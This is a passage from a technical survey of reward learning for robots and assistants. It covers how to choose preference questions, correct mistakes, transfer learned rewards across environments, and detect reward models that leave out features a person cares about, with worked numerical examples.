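Before the wall comes down, a designer can have the robot account for likely layouts when it scores its questions, or have it learn from the person in several environments. Afterwards, the robot can act and accept correction, or ask about the unrated pear once the answer matters.

### Scoring questions by later behaviour

Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, let the designer decide when two reward functions are alike enough for the intended use. The designer supplies a measure $f(w,w')$, which is higher the more alike the rewards with weights $w$ and $w'$ are in the place of use. The learner would like its reward to agree with the true one, but it doesn't know the true one. It therefore draws two reward functions from its posterior, lets one stand in for the truth,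 and asks the question that should most increase their agreement on average. For a question $Q$ with possible answers $q$, the score is

$$\sum_q\frac{\mathbb{E}_{w,w'}\big[P(q\mid Q,w)\,P(q\mid Q,w')\,f(w,w')\big]}{\mathbb{E}_{w}\big[P(q\mid Q,w)\big]}$$

Each term is the probability of an answer multiplied by the expected agreement after that answer. The learner can score every question with one set of draws from its current posterior, and it needs to plan a policy for each draw only if $f$ requires one.

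Suppose that in nine out of ten layouts of the food grid, the best route depends on whether the person prefers the apple or the corn, and in the tenth it depends on whether they prefer the cherry or the pear. The robot knows neither preference. Let $f$ be the share of layouts in which two reward functions lead to the same route. Before any question, $f$ averages 0.5 for two randomly drawn reward functions. A reliable answer about either pair gives one bit of information about the reward, but an answer about the apple and the corn raises the average to 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95, while an answer about the cherry and the pear raises it to only 0.55.

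Ellis and colleagues tested three measures:

- Log-likelihood: how well each reward function predicts the choices that the other would make in a set of comparisons from the place of use.
- EPIC distance: how far apart two reward functions are once potential shaping and scale have been removed.
- $\rho$-projection: how differently two reward functions rank a set of behaviours from the place of use. Each behaviour gets a share proportional to $e^{R}$, where $R$ is its return, and the measure compares the two lists of shares.

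Information gain about the weights, which amounts to whole-reward learning, is a special case. If $f$ is the log of $w$'s probability under the updated posterior, then $w'$ drops out of the formula and the score becomes the negative of the remaining entropy.

Ellis and colleagues ran three experiments. In each, the learner asked simulated users about behaviour in one domain, and the researchers tested its learned reward in another. The users picked the truly better option about 95 per cent of the time.

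The first experiment used artificial behaviours with 15 features. In the new domain, ten of these features were always close to −1 or +1 instead of following a normal distribution. In the second experiment, the learner used a Sawyer robot arm to ask where a patient wanted a spoon held, and the reward then had to work for a different arm, the Jaco. The third used Reddit comments. The learner asked about writing quality in a veterinary forum, then had to judge comments in a philosophy forum, using features such as readability and sentiment.

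The new method beat information gain in all three experiments, on every measure tested, by up to 85 per cent. In the first experiment, each version did best on the measure it was designed to improve. On the Reddit task, however, the log-likelihood version eventually did best even on the $\rho$-projection measure. Ellis and colleagues suggest this may be because the method looks only one question ahead.

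That limit can also make the method miss useful questions. In the flatmates example, if $f$ records whether two reward functions lead to the same advice, asking either question alone leaves the expected agreement at one half. The experiments compared the method only with information gain, so they don't show whether it beats IDRL or maximum regret. They also measured agreement between rewards instead of the regret of a policy.

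The designer also has to supply examples of behaviour from the place of use. If no example includes a route to the pear, $f$ cannot detect disagreement about pears. And if $f$ counts disagreements without weighing them, a harmless mistake counts as much as a disastrous one. A designer could avoid this by setting $f$ to the negative regret between two reward functions, but this would require planning for every draw.

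### Correcting mistakes as tasks arrive

Nobody has to predict the later environments if the person is willing to correct the system in each one. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) studies a system that does a series of tasks for the same person. Each task has a known goal, such as parking a car. The person also has preferences, unknown to the system, that apply to every task, such as courtesy to pedestrians. The reward is the sum of the two.

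The system keeps track of the standing preferences that are still possible. With $d$ unknown weights, they form a region in $d$ dimensions, which the system encloses in an ellipsoid, or stretched ball. For each task, it then does the following:

1. Plan for the weights at the centre of the ellipsoid.
2. Show the plan to the person, who accepts it if it would lose no more than $\epsilon$. Otherwise the person demonstrates the best policy.
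3. After a demonstration, discard the half of the ellipsoid that favours the person's policy less than the centre did.
4. Enclose the remaining half in the smallest possible new ellipsoid.

With ten weights, every mistake shrinks the ellipsoid's volume by at least 4 per cent. The ellipsoid cannot shrink for ever, because the system never discards weights that are very close to the true ones. If every weight lies between −1 and 1, the number of mistakes $M$ therefore has a limit:

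$$M\le 2d(d+1)\ln\frac{4\sqrt d}{\epsilon}$$

For ten weights and $\epsilon=0.1$, this is about 1,065 mistakes, however many tasks the system faces. Amin and colleagues also proved that, for the worst possible sequence of tasks, the number of mistakes grows at least in proportion to $d\ln(1/\epsilon)$. Ordinary sequences can lead to far fewer mistakes. If the tasks are all alike, one demonstration may be enough.

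The bound limits how many mistakes the system makes, but not how much harm they do. Breaking an heirloom and taking a detour that loses slightly more than $\epsilon$ each count as one mistake. The mistakes do no damage if the person checks plans before the system carries them out, but the person then has to check every one. In another version, the person watches the system act and steps in when it chooses a bad action. The person then demonstrates what to do from that point, because a demonstration from the start might never reach the same situation.

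Learning is much faster if the system can choose the tasks. In Amin and colleagues' setup, the person in each state can either stay or leave for a reference state worth 0. The system adds a known bonus or penalty for staying, and the person's choice shows whether the state's own reward is above or below a threshold. Each demonstration halves the range of possible rewards for every state at once, so seven are enough to find every reward to within 0.01, however many states there are. But each demonstration has to show what the person would do in every state, and few real environments can be changed so freely.

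### Learning in environments that differ enough

A designer who can't build ideal tasks may still be able to choose where people demonstrate. Metelli, Ramponi and colleagues (2021), in *Provably Efficient Learning of Transferable Rewards*, state a condition under which a reward learned from a perfect expert in one environment will work in another. Every reward function that explains the expert's behaviour in the old environment must also explain what the expert would do in the new one:

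$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{old}}\subseteq\mathcal{R}_{\text{new}}$$

This condition easily fails. Suppose an expert who is sure to get either an apple or corn chooses the apple. The apple and the corn might be worth 4 and 1 to the expert, or 3 and 2. If the robot faces a slippery path and reaches the apple only half the time, but can still be sure of the corn, it should go for the apple if the values are 4 and 1, since the apple's expected value is 2, and take the corn if they are 3 and 2, since the apple's expected value is then 1.5. Metelli and colleagues consider the condition unavoidable if the learner sees only a perfect expert in a single environment.

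If the condition holds and the designer already knows the new environment, the learner can concentrate on the parts of the old environment that matter in the new one. TRAVEL, an algorithm by Metelli and colleagues, works out which policies might be nearly optimal in the new environment, then takes more samples of the states and actions that those policies would often use. On a chain of six states, it reached near-optimal performance with less than half the samples that uniform sampling needed, although uniform sampling seemed to do better at first. However, a single visit to a state reveals what a perfect expert does there, so most of these samples only helped the learner find out what the actions do and revealed nothing more about preferences.

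Watching the expert in two environments can remove the ambiguity, but only if the environments differ enough. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives an example where they don't. In one environment the expert's actions have no effect on what happens next, and in the other a single action has a very slight effect. The expert, who sometimes errs, behaves almost at random in both. A learner with perfect knowledge of this behaviour could work out the reward up to a constant, but one with limited demonstrations might settle on the true reward with its sign reversed, which fits the behaviour nearly as well. In a third environment, where actions matter, that reward leads the learner to seek what the expert avoids.

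The paper measures the difference between two environments by an angle $\theta$, which compares the changes to the reward that each environment would leave undetected. If the expert is within $\hat\epsilon$ of optimal under the learned reward in both, the loss in any new environment is at most

$$\frac{C\,\hat\epsilon}{\sin^2(\theta/2)}$$

where $C$ depends on the problem and is often very large. At an angle of 10 degrees, this limit is 66 times as high as at 90 degrees. In a test on a windy grid, one expert faced a north wind and the other an east wind. Stronger winds made the two environments less alike, and the learned reward then worked better with a south wind. A reward learned in only one environment comes with a guarantee only for environments similar to it.

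Villin and colleagues let the learner choose where to request each demonstration. It first tries every environment in turn, then picks the one where a demonstration would reveal most about the most uncertain parts of the reward. This helped when some environments were much more informative than others. After 100 demonstrations, the largest loss in 1,000 new environments was 0.14, against 0.20 for a learner that kept taking the environments in turn. Choosing this way made little difference when all the training environments differed strongly from one another.

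In a test with 100 mazes, a version without the initial round needed 20 demonstrations to do as well across those mazes as taking the mazes in turn did with 100 demonstrations. It often chose mazes where walls blocked every goal. The expert wandered at random in these mazes, which showed that all squares without a goal were worth the same.

### Asking when the answer matters

The methods so far either prepare the system before use or correct it after a mistake. A system can also keep its posterior and ask when a decision depends on something it doesn't know. In the assistance framework of Shah and colleagues, a system learns what the person wants while helping them. *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (2022) explains that this lets the system reduce the uncertainty that matters for its decisions.

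The framework builds on *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), which treats the person and the robot as partners who share a reward that only the person knows. Under the best joint strategy, the person has a reason to teach, for instance by giving a demonstration that is less efficient but clearer. *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences* (Myers, Bıyık and Sadigh, 2023) applies a similar idea to robots already at work. The robot asks the person to choose between two actions, and it uses the expected value of the answer to decide what to ask and when.

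On the food grid, the robot could wait until the wall comes down to ask about the pear. If every good route starts with the cherry, it could then ask its question and collect the cherry while it waits for a reply. It has to ask before the routes split because it cannot turn back with only four moves, so a robot that considers only its next step would ask too late.

Asking during use is especially valuable before an irreversible action, because even a small chance of a large loss can justify a question, as with the vase. Suppose a robot clearing a garage finds an old box. It can set the box aside and ask before throwing it out. The designer, if interviewed beforehand, would have had to think of old boxes and everything else a garage might contain.

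If the robot can't reach the owner, it has to decide without an answer. A robot that maximises expected return throws the box out if the owner is unlikely enough to want it. A more cautious robot leaves the box, and may end up leaving almost everything in the garage.

The robot may also fail to notice that it needs to ask, either because it is overconfident, as when it guesses the pear's value from the apple's, or because the person has changed. Suppose the robot's variance for the apple starts at 4 and falls to 0.05 after 20 ratings with an error variance of 1. The robot then sees almost no value in another rating, even if the person no longer likes apples. A designer can allow for this by letting the variance grow over time. If it grows by 0.5 a month, it exceeds 3 after six months, and asking again can become worthwhile.

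### What each approach requires

| Approach | What the person has to do | What it assumes about the future |
|---|---|---|
| Score questions by later behaviour | Answer a limited number of questions before use | The designer has typical examples of later behaviour |
| Correct mistakes | Check every task and demonstrate after each mistake | Preferences stay the same, and people notice mistakes and can tolerate them |
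| Learn in varied environments | Give demonstrations in several environments before use | The training environments reveal whatever later ones depend on |
| Ask during use | Answer when a question comes up | The person replies in time, and the system recognises that it needs to ask |

The approaches are hard to compare by number of questions, because a demonstration takes far more effort than a comparison, and checking a plan takes effort even when the plan is good. Asking during use usually needs the fewest answers, and it suits a household robot whose owner is nearby. A robot in the deep sea may have no one to ask in time, so its designer has to rely on questions or demonstrations beforehand. Correction works best where mistakes do little harm and tasks resemble one another.

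A designer can also combine the two approaches by having the robot ask beforehand about layouts that are likely or dangerous, and about others only when they arise. If the robot keeps its posterior, the early answers help it recognise which later questions are still worth asking.

### How a wider range leads back to the whole reward

Extending IDRL's calculation to several layouts shows how the savings from skipped questions disappear. Let $p_E$ be the probability of layout $E$ and let $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ be the two candidate routes in it. The robot can then choose the question that most reduces

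$$\sum_E p_E\;\mathrm{Var}\big[G_E(\pi_1)-G_E(\pi_2)\big]$$

Take the same beliefs as in the earlier IDRL example, with variances of 9 for the cherry and the pear, 4 for the apple and 1 for the corn. One layout turns on the apple and the corn, and the other on the cherry and the pear. The table shows how much one rating reduces the sum:

| Food rated | First layout only | Second layout one time in ten | Both equally likely |
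|---|---|---|---|
| Cherry | 0 | 0.81 | 4.05 |
| Pear | 0 | 0.81 | 4.05 |
| Apple | 3.2 | 2.88 | 1.6 |
| Corn | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.25 |

If the second layout comes up one time in ten, ratings of the cherry and the pear are already more useful than a rating of the corn. If the two layouts are equally likely, the robot ranks the foods in the same order as a whole-reward learner. Adding a layout for each of the other four pairs of foods, with all six equally likely, wouldn't change the numbers in the last column.

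Amin and colleagues proved that when rewards depend only on the state, two reward functions have the same best policies in every possible task only if they differ by a constant. They also showed that once their system can no longer make a mistake in any task, each of its weights must be within $\epsilon$ of the true one. A system that is ready for every possible task has therefore learned the whole reward, apart from a constant that never affects its choices.

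This can happen even when the range is narrow. In *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023) consider an expert who errs in a known way and obeys limits, such as a cap on time spent in a dangerous area. They proved that the learner must know the true reward up to a constant to be certain that the learned reward will give the expert's policy under every small change in the dynamics and any setting of the limits. Limits can hide part of the reward. If a doctor allows someone pears on at most three days in four, and they eat pears exactly that often, their behaviour doesn't show how many more they would eat without the limit.

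This result requires the learned policy to match the expert's exactly. If some loss is acceptable, a reward learned in one environment can still work in similar ones, even if it is only partly known. A learner that weights environments by their probability can also ignore details of the reward that matter only in very unlikely environments.

The choice between the two kinds of learning matters less when the reward is described with a few features, because the whole reward is then only a few numbers. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give a condition under which demonstrations in a single environment determine all of these numbers exactly. A designer who knows how actions work in that environment can check the condition before anyone gives a demonstration. The guarantee holds only if the features include everything the person cares about.

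## When the reward model omits what matters

A navigation system has to pick one of two routes for a passenger. It describes each route by speed and comfort, and assumes that more of either is never worse, so both weights are zero or above. The passenger also hates noise, but the system's reward functions leave noise out. The passenger's true weights are 1 for speed, 1 for comfort and −2 for noise:

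| Route | Speed | Comfort | Noise | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| B | 4 | 2 | 0 | 6 |

Route A scores higher on both features in the model, so no reward function that the system considers ranks B higher. The system takes A without asking anything, and the passenger loses 6 on every trip. This happens because the hypothesis space, the set of reward functions that the system considers possible, is misspecified, meaning that none of those functions matches what the passenger wants.

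### Why the missing question looks worthless

A learner judges whether a question is relevant by looking only at the reward functions in its hypothesis space. For the two routes, all of them agree that

$$G_w(B)-G_w(A)=-(w_{\text{speed}}+w_{\text{comfort}})\;\le\;0$$

No answer would make the system switch to B, so every question has a value of information of zero. Guarding against the worst case doesn't help, because the learner searches for it among the same reward functions, and A's maximum regret across them is 0. IDRL would draw A every time and have no second candidate to compare it with.

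The unrated pear on the food grid was a milder problem because the robot's posterior had a wide variance for it. The navigation system's posterior has no entry for noise, and the system can still be completely certain of A.

A whole-reward learner has the same gap in its model but is more likely to come across evidence of it. To find out how the passenger weighs speed against comfort, it might compare A with a silent route that scores 3 for speed and 5 for comfort. The passenger picks the silent route, which implies that comfort matters more than speed. The learner might then compare A with another silent route, which scores 7 for speed and 1 for comfort. The passenger picks the silent route again, which implies that speed matters more than comfort. No weights in the model make both routes better than A. (This takes some luck. If the other two routes had been as noisy as A, the noise would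 have cancelled out and nothing would have looked wrong.)

The decision-relevant learner could have exposed the gap just by asking whether the passenger prefers A or B. Suppose it assumes that both weights are at least 0.5 and that answers follow the Bradley-Terry model with $\beta=1$. It then gives the passenger at most a 27 per cent chance of picking B, but the true chance is 99.8 per cent. Three independent answers for B would have a probability of at most 2 per cent under any weights it allows.

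Besides asking, the learner has to check whether any of its hypotheses explains the answers, because Bayes' rule only compares the hypotheses with each other. Answers that favor B shift the probabilities towards the lowest weights allowed, 0.5 and 0.5, but A still scores higher with those weights.

### How a wrong model chooses the wrong questions

*Modern Bayesian Experimental Design* (2023) explains that methods that choose their own data are especially sensitive to misspecification because they use the model to gather the data as well as to fit it. The choice of data can also affect how well later checks of the model work.

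Suppose the annoyance that noise causes grows with the square of its level, from 0 at level 0 to 100 at level 10, but a learner assumes it grows in a straight line. The most efficient way to learn a straight line is to ask only about levels 0 and 10. The line through those two points predicts an annoyance of 50 at level 5, but the true value is 25. Its mean squared error across all levels is six times that of a line fitted to evenly spread questions. If annoyance did grow in a straight line, asking only about the two ends would have been better than spreading the questions evenly.

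*Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning* (Sloman, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2022) reports the same effect in simulated preference learning. The learner chose from 200 gambles, each with one possible gain and one possible loss, and asked whether a simulated person would accept them. It assumed that people weigh each outcome by its probability, as expected utility theory prescribes. When the simulated people did so, choosing questions by information gain led to accurate predictions faster than choosing at random. When they instead followed prospect theory, which more closely describes how people treat risk, choosing by information gain ended up producing less accurate predictions than choosing at random. The gap generally widened as the model's fit got worse.

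A bound by Tang, Sloman and Kaski (2025), in *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying*, shows how the choice of questions can magnify a fault in the model. It limits the mean squared error in use to

$$C\left(B^2+\frac{K}{n}+I\right)$$

Here $B$ is the largest error made by the best model in the hypothesis space, $n$ is the number of answers, and $K$ depends on the number of models and the confidence required. $I$ measures whether the error from the wrong model and the error from limited data add or offset each other. $C$ is the largest ratio of how often a case comes up in use to how often the learner asks about it. If a case makes up 10 per cent of later use but 1 per cent of the questions, $C$ is at least 10. Collecting more answers reduces $K/n$ but does not change $CB^2$.

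If a learner skips a case altogether, as decision-relevant learning does on purpose, $C$ is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing. But Sloman and Tang's experiments used information gain about the model's parameters, so they are only indirect evidence about rules based on regret or value of information.

On three problems outside preference learning, including when to take blood samples in a drug study, Tang and colleagues also tested new rules for choosing questions. One rule multiplies information gain by a factor that favours questions resembling later use. Another adds a preference for questions where the error from limited data is likely to offset the model's own error. The second rule led to the best predictions on all three problems when the model was wrong. On two of them, its questions resembled later use less than any other method's, so making questions representative is not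 the only way to limit the damage from a wrong model.

### A missing feature or a wrong model of answering

The passenger's choice of B has several possible explanations. If they chose it because A is noisy, the system needs a feature for noise. If they chose it because B appeared first on the screen, the system needs a better model of how people answer, and adding a noise feature would make it infer a dislike of noise that the passenger doesn't have.

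Most theoretical results concern the second kind of error. They assume that the true reward is in the hypothesis space and ask what happens if the learner misunderstands how people act on it. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) worked out which mistakes of this kind a learner can make and still, with unlimited demonstrations, find a reward with the right best policies:

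- A learner that assumes perfect behaviour has no guarantee if that assumption is wrong in any way.
- A learner that assumes people choose actions in proportion to $e^{\beta Q}$ can be wrong about $\beta$. It can even be wrong about the formula, as long as people try every action and choose the best one most often in each situation.
- Neither learner has a guarantee if it is wrong about how much people discount the future or about what their actions do.

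Skalse and Abate (2024) showed in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that even a small mistake about the discount factor or the effects of actions can lead to a large error in the inferred reward. They measured the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0, where both rank all policies the same way, to 1, where the rankings are opposite. For the usual models of behaviour, no guarantee of a distance below 0.5 between the inferred and true rewards is possible, however small the mistake. These are worst cases over all reward functions. Restricting the reward functions considered can remove some of these cases, but it may also exclude the true reward.

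Hong and Bhatia (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, also found that small, carefully constructed biases in behaviour can cause arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward. But their conclusion was more hopeful, because under further assumptions the error in the reward grows at most in proportion to the error in the model of the person. Skalse and Abate object that one of these assumptions is hard to interpret, and that Hong and Bhatia leave open whether it usually holds.

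In the experiments in *Human irrationality* (2021), wrongly assuming the $e^{\beta Q}$ model did more harm than the biases themselves did when the robot knew about them. In one example, a person looks at most four steps ahead, so they walk to a nearby reward and never consider a better one further away. A robot that assumes they considered both concludes that the nearby reward is about as good as the distant one, or better.

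Behaviour alone may not show which of a learner's assumptions is wrong. Skalse and Abate cite a proof by Armstrong and Mindermann that a preference for simple explanations is not enough to recover both the reward and the model of behaviour from a single set of data. A designer can still rule out some explanations by changing the questions. Shuffling the order of the routes would show whether the passenger just picks the first one, and asking why they chose B might reveal the reason directly.

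### Measuring how badly every hypothesis fits

Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical* *Corrections*, built a check into the learning itself. Most learners fix $\beta$ in advance. Theirs estimates it together with the weights $w$, keeping every weight vector at length 1 so that the values of $\beta$ are comparable. If some weights explain the person's behaviour well, they receive a high $\beta$. If the most probable $\beta$ is below a threshold $\epsilon$ for every set of weights,

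$$\arg\max_{\beta}P(\beta\mid w,\text{data})<\epsilon\quad\text{for all }w,$$

then the robot cannot explain the behaviour, and it can stop and ask for clarification.

Suppose the passenger compares five different pairs of routes like A and B and picks the quieter one each time. Every set of weights in the model favours the noisier route, so the best-fitting $\beta$ is 0 for all of them, which treats the answers as coin flips. Coin flips would produce five such choices in a row only 3 per cent of the time. A careless passenger would pick the quieter route about half the time, so such consistent answers suggest that the model is missing a feature.

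Bobu and colleagues tested the check with 12 people, who guided a robot arm as it carried a cup of coffee from a shelf to a table. The robot's model included the arm's efficiency, its distance from the table and its distance from a laptop. When people steered the cup away from the laptop, the robot assigned a high $\beta$ to the correct weights in 10 of the 12 demonstrations. When people kept the cup away from their own bodies, a distance the model left out, the robot assigned low confidence to every set of weights.

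The check failed when a known feature could explain the same behavior as the missing one. From a different starting position, some of the paths that avoided the person's body also avoided the laptop, so the robot inferred with high confidence that the laptop mattered. Other people's paths did not avoid the laptop, so combining all 12 demonstrations lowered that confidence. A richer model makes this failure more likely because it can explain any one demonstration in more ways, so varied evidence is needed to show that no single explanation fits all the demonstrations.

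A robot can also wrongly infer that its model omits a feature. When people had to keep the cup close to the table, the robot's formula favoured lowering it immediately, but most people lowered it gradually. A single demonstration therefore looked like poor evidence for the feature, even though the model included it. The robot could identify the feature from all 12 demonstrations together.

In a second study, 12 participants pushed the arm to correct its movements. When they corrected the angle of the cup, which the model left out, a robot with a fixed $\beta$ wrongly changed other parts of its behaviour. A robot that estimated $\beta$ mostly ignored those corrections and had lower regret, though it still didn't learn how people wanted the cup angled. When the model did include the feature that people were correcting, the two robots did about equally well. Participants noticed less unintended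 learning with the robot that estimated $\beta$, but they didn't rate it significantly better at completing the task or understanding what they wanted.

The check also needs answers to work on. The navigation system asked nothing, so it has no data that could lower its confidence.

### Setting some questions aside

Every question looks worthless when judged by the model, so the designer has to decide without it how many questions to reserve for checking. Suppose the designer thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that the model omits something that would lose the passenger 6 per trip. A question sure to reveal the omission is worth 0.05 × 6 = 0.3 per trip. If the penalty for asking is 1, the total expected gain exceeds it after four trips.

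Random comparisons are the simplest choice. If a share $p$ of possible comparisons would reveal the gap, then $k$ random ones include at least one of these with probability

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

Ten questions reveal the gap 89 per cent of the time when $p$ is 20 per cent, but only 18 per cent of the time when $p$ is 2 per cent. Random comparisons therefore work best for omissions that affect many choices. For the decision at hand, it is usually better to compare the policy the system is about to follow with a few real alternatives, including some that the model ranks well below it. The question about A and B is an example of such a comparison.

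Sloman and colleagues recommend adding exploratory questions to the ones the model selects. Their evidence comes from purely random questions, so it doesn't show what share of questions should be exploratory. When the model is right, each exploratory question replaces a more useful one.

Another partial remedy they found is to assume that people's answers contain more error than they really do. In a simulation where the learner fitted a straight line to a curve, raising the assumed error removed the disadvantage of choosing questions by information gain. It did so even when the learner kept its original questions, so the benefit came from interpreting the answers more cautiously. However, the learner then needs more answers to become confident. *Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference* (2025) goes further and replaces Bayes' rule with a more robust way of updating, both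 when choosing questions and when learning from the answers.

Neither remedy would help the passenger, because A still ranks first under every combination of weights for speed and comfort, however cautiously the system interprets answers. The system needs a new feature, and the quickest way to find one may be to ask an open-ended question, such as "Is there anything else about these routes that matters to you?" If the passenger thinks of it, they can name in one reply a concern that hundreds of comparisons of speed and comfort would miss.

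### Adding features in conversation

A free-text reply helps only if the system can turn it into part of the reward model. In *GUIDE*, Tiwari, Jabarian and colleagues (2026) built a system that does this for investment advice. During a discovery phase of at least two turns, the system only proposes new dimensions of preference, such as a liking for sustainable funds. It then enters a calibration phase, using comparisons and other questions to learn how much each dimension matters.

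When the investor writes a sentence, a language model scores how strongly it bears on each existing dimension, and the system updates its posterior. The language model also picks out ideas that match no existing dimension, and the system can propose these as new ones. The system accepts a new dimension only if measured features of the portfolios can represent it and no existing dimension covers those features. If the system finds a new dimension during calibration, it returns to discovery.

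Tiwari and colleagues tested GUIDE on five simulated investors, each played by a language model with hidden preferences. The system had 15 turns to recommend one of 75 portfolios, and they ran each test 50 times. The table shows the share of the initial regret that each version removed per turn, up to its best result. The first two versions asked the investor only to compare portfolios once any discovery phase was over:

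| Simulated investor | No discovery | With discovery | Full GUIDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive young investor | 0.198 | 0.237 | 0.316 |
| Balanced mid-career investor | 0.100 | 0.245 | 0.246 |
| Conservative retiree | 0.063 | 0.075 | 0.112 |
| Balanced, with a concern for sustainability | 0.014 | 0.244 | 0.248 |
| Balanced, with a concern for global spread | 0.034 | 0.281 | 0.128 |

Discovery helped most with the last two investors, whom the researchers designed to have less obvious concerns. Adding more question types usually helped early on but slowed progress with the last investor. With some investors, full GUIDE's recommendations also became less stable in later turns, and the comparison-only version ended with lower regret.

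The test was easier than a real interview in two ways. A simulated investor has fixed preferences and can describe them on request, whereas a person may not think of noise until they experience it. The hidden preferences also depended only on features that the system had already measured for every portfolio. If nobody has recorded how noisy the routes are, a navigation system built like GUIDE could not represent a passenger's complaint about noise. The designer would then have to collect new data or let the passenger choose the route.

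### Features that people taught poorly

Sometimes the model includes a concern that the person's teaching barely covered. Someone showing a robot how to carry coffee may steer carefully around a laptop but pay little attention to how close the cup comes to their own body. The robot may then conclude that distance from people doesn't matter. If it starts asking questions with that belief, it uses the first few to correct the mistake.

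Merker and colleagues reshape the robot's starting belief before it asks anything. They use the variation in the demonstrations to separate features that the person taught well from those they taught poorly, and a language model to identify features that are irrelevant to the task. Each group gets a different prior:

| Feature | Starting estimate of its weight | Starting certainty |
|---|---|---|
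| Taught well | The value learned from the demonstrations | Unchanged |
| Taught poorly | 0 | None |
| Irrelevant | 0 | Higher the more likely it is to be irrelevant |

The robot still chooses questions by information gain, but most of its uncertainty is now about the poorly taught features, so it asks mostly about those.

In two simulated tasks, a robot arm carried coffee or a kitchen utensil past people and objects. Each task had four relevant features and four irrelevant ones, and the demonstrations neglected one or two of the relevant features. Averaged over 20 such cases, the reshaped prior led to 13.0 per cent more reward than the standard method after five questions, and 11.3 per cent more after ten. The largest gain, 30.8 per cent, came after four questions in a case where the demonstrations had neglected both the distance to a person and whether the utensil pointed at them. Flattening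 the belief about poorly taught features seems to have mattered most, since a version that only discounted irrelevant features did less well.

In a study with 12 participants who each answered ten questions per task, the reshaped prior and the robot's explanations of which features to look at each improved the learned reward, and using both improved it more. Explanations also made the questions easier to answer and lowered the perceived workload. However, participants didn't significantly prefer them, and some wanted to weigh all the features together. The simulations support weighing features together. When the demonstrations had neglected only one feature, the benefit of explanations peaked after a few questions and then declined, because the answers never showed how to balance that feature against the others.

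The study gave the robot the correct grouping of features, so it didn't test what happens when that grouping is wrong. In simulation, treating a well-taught feature as poorly taught made the robot perform worse at first, until the answers to its questions replaced the information it had discarded.

The method also starts from a list of candidate features. When the passenger's demonstrations neglect noise, the reshaped prior directs questions at it only if noise is on the list. Explanations could make a missing feature harder to find, because a passenger who follows an instruction to look only at speed will pick route A over route B, and that answer fits the faulty model.
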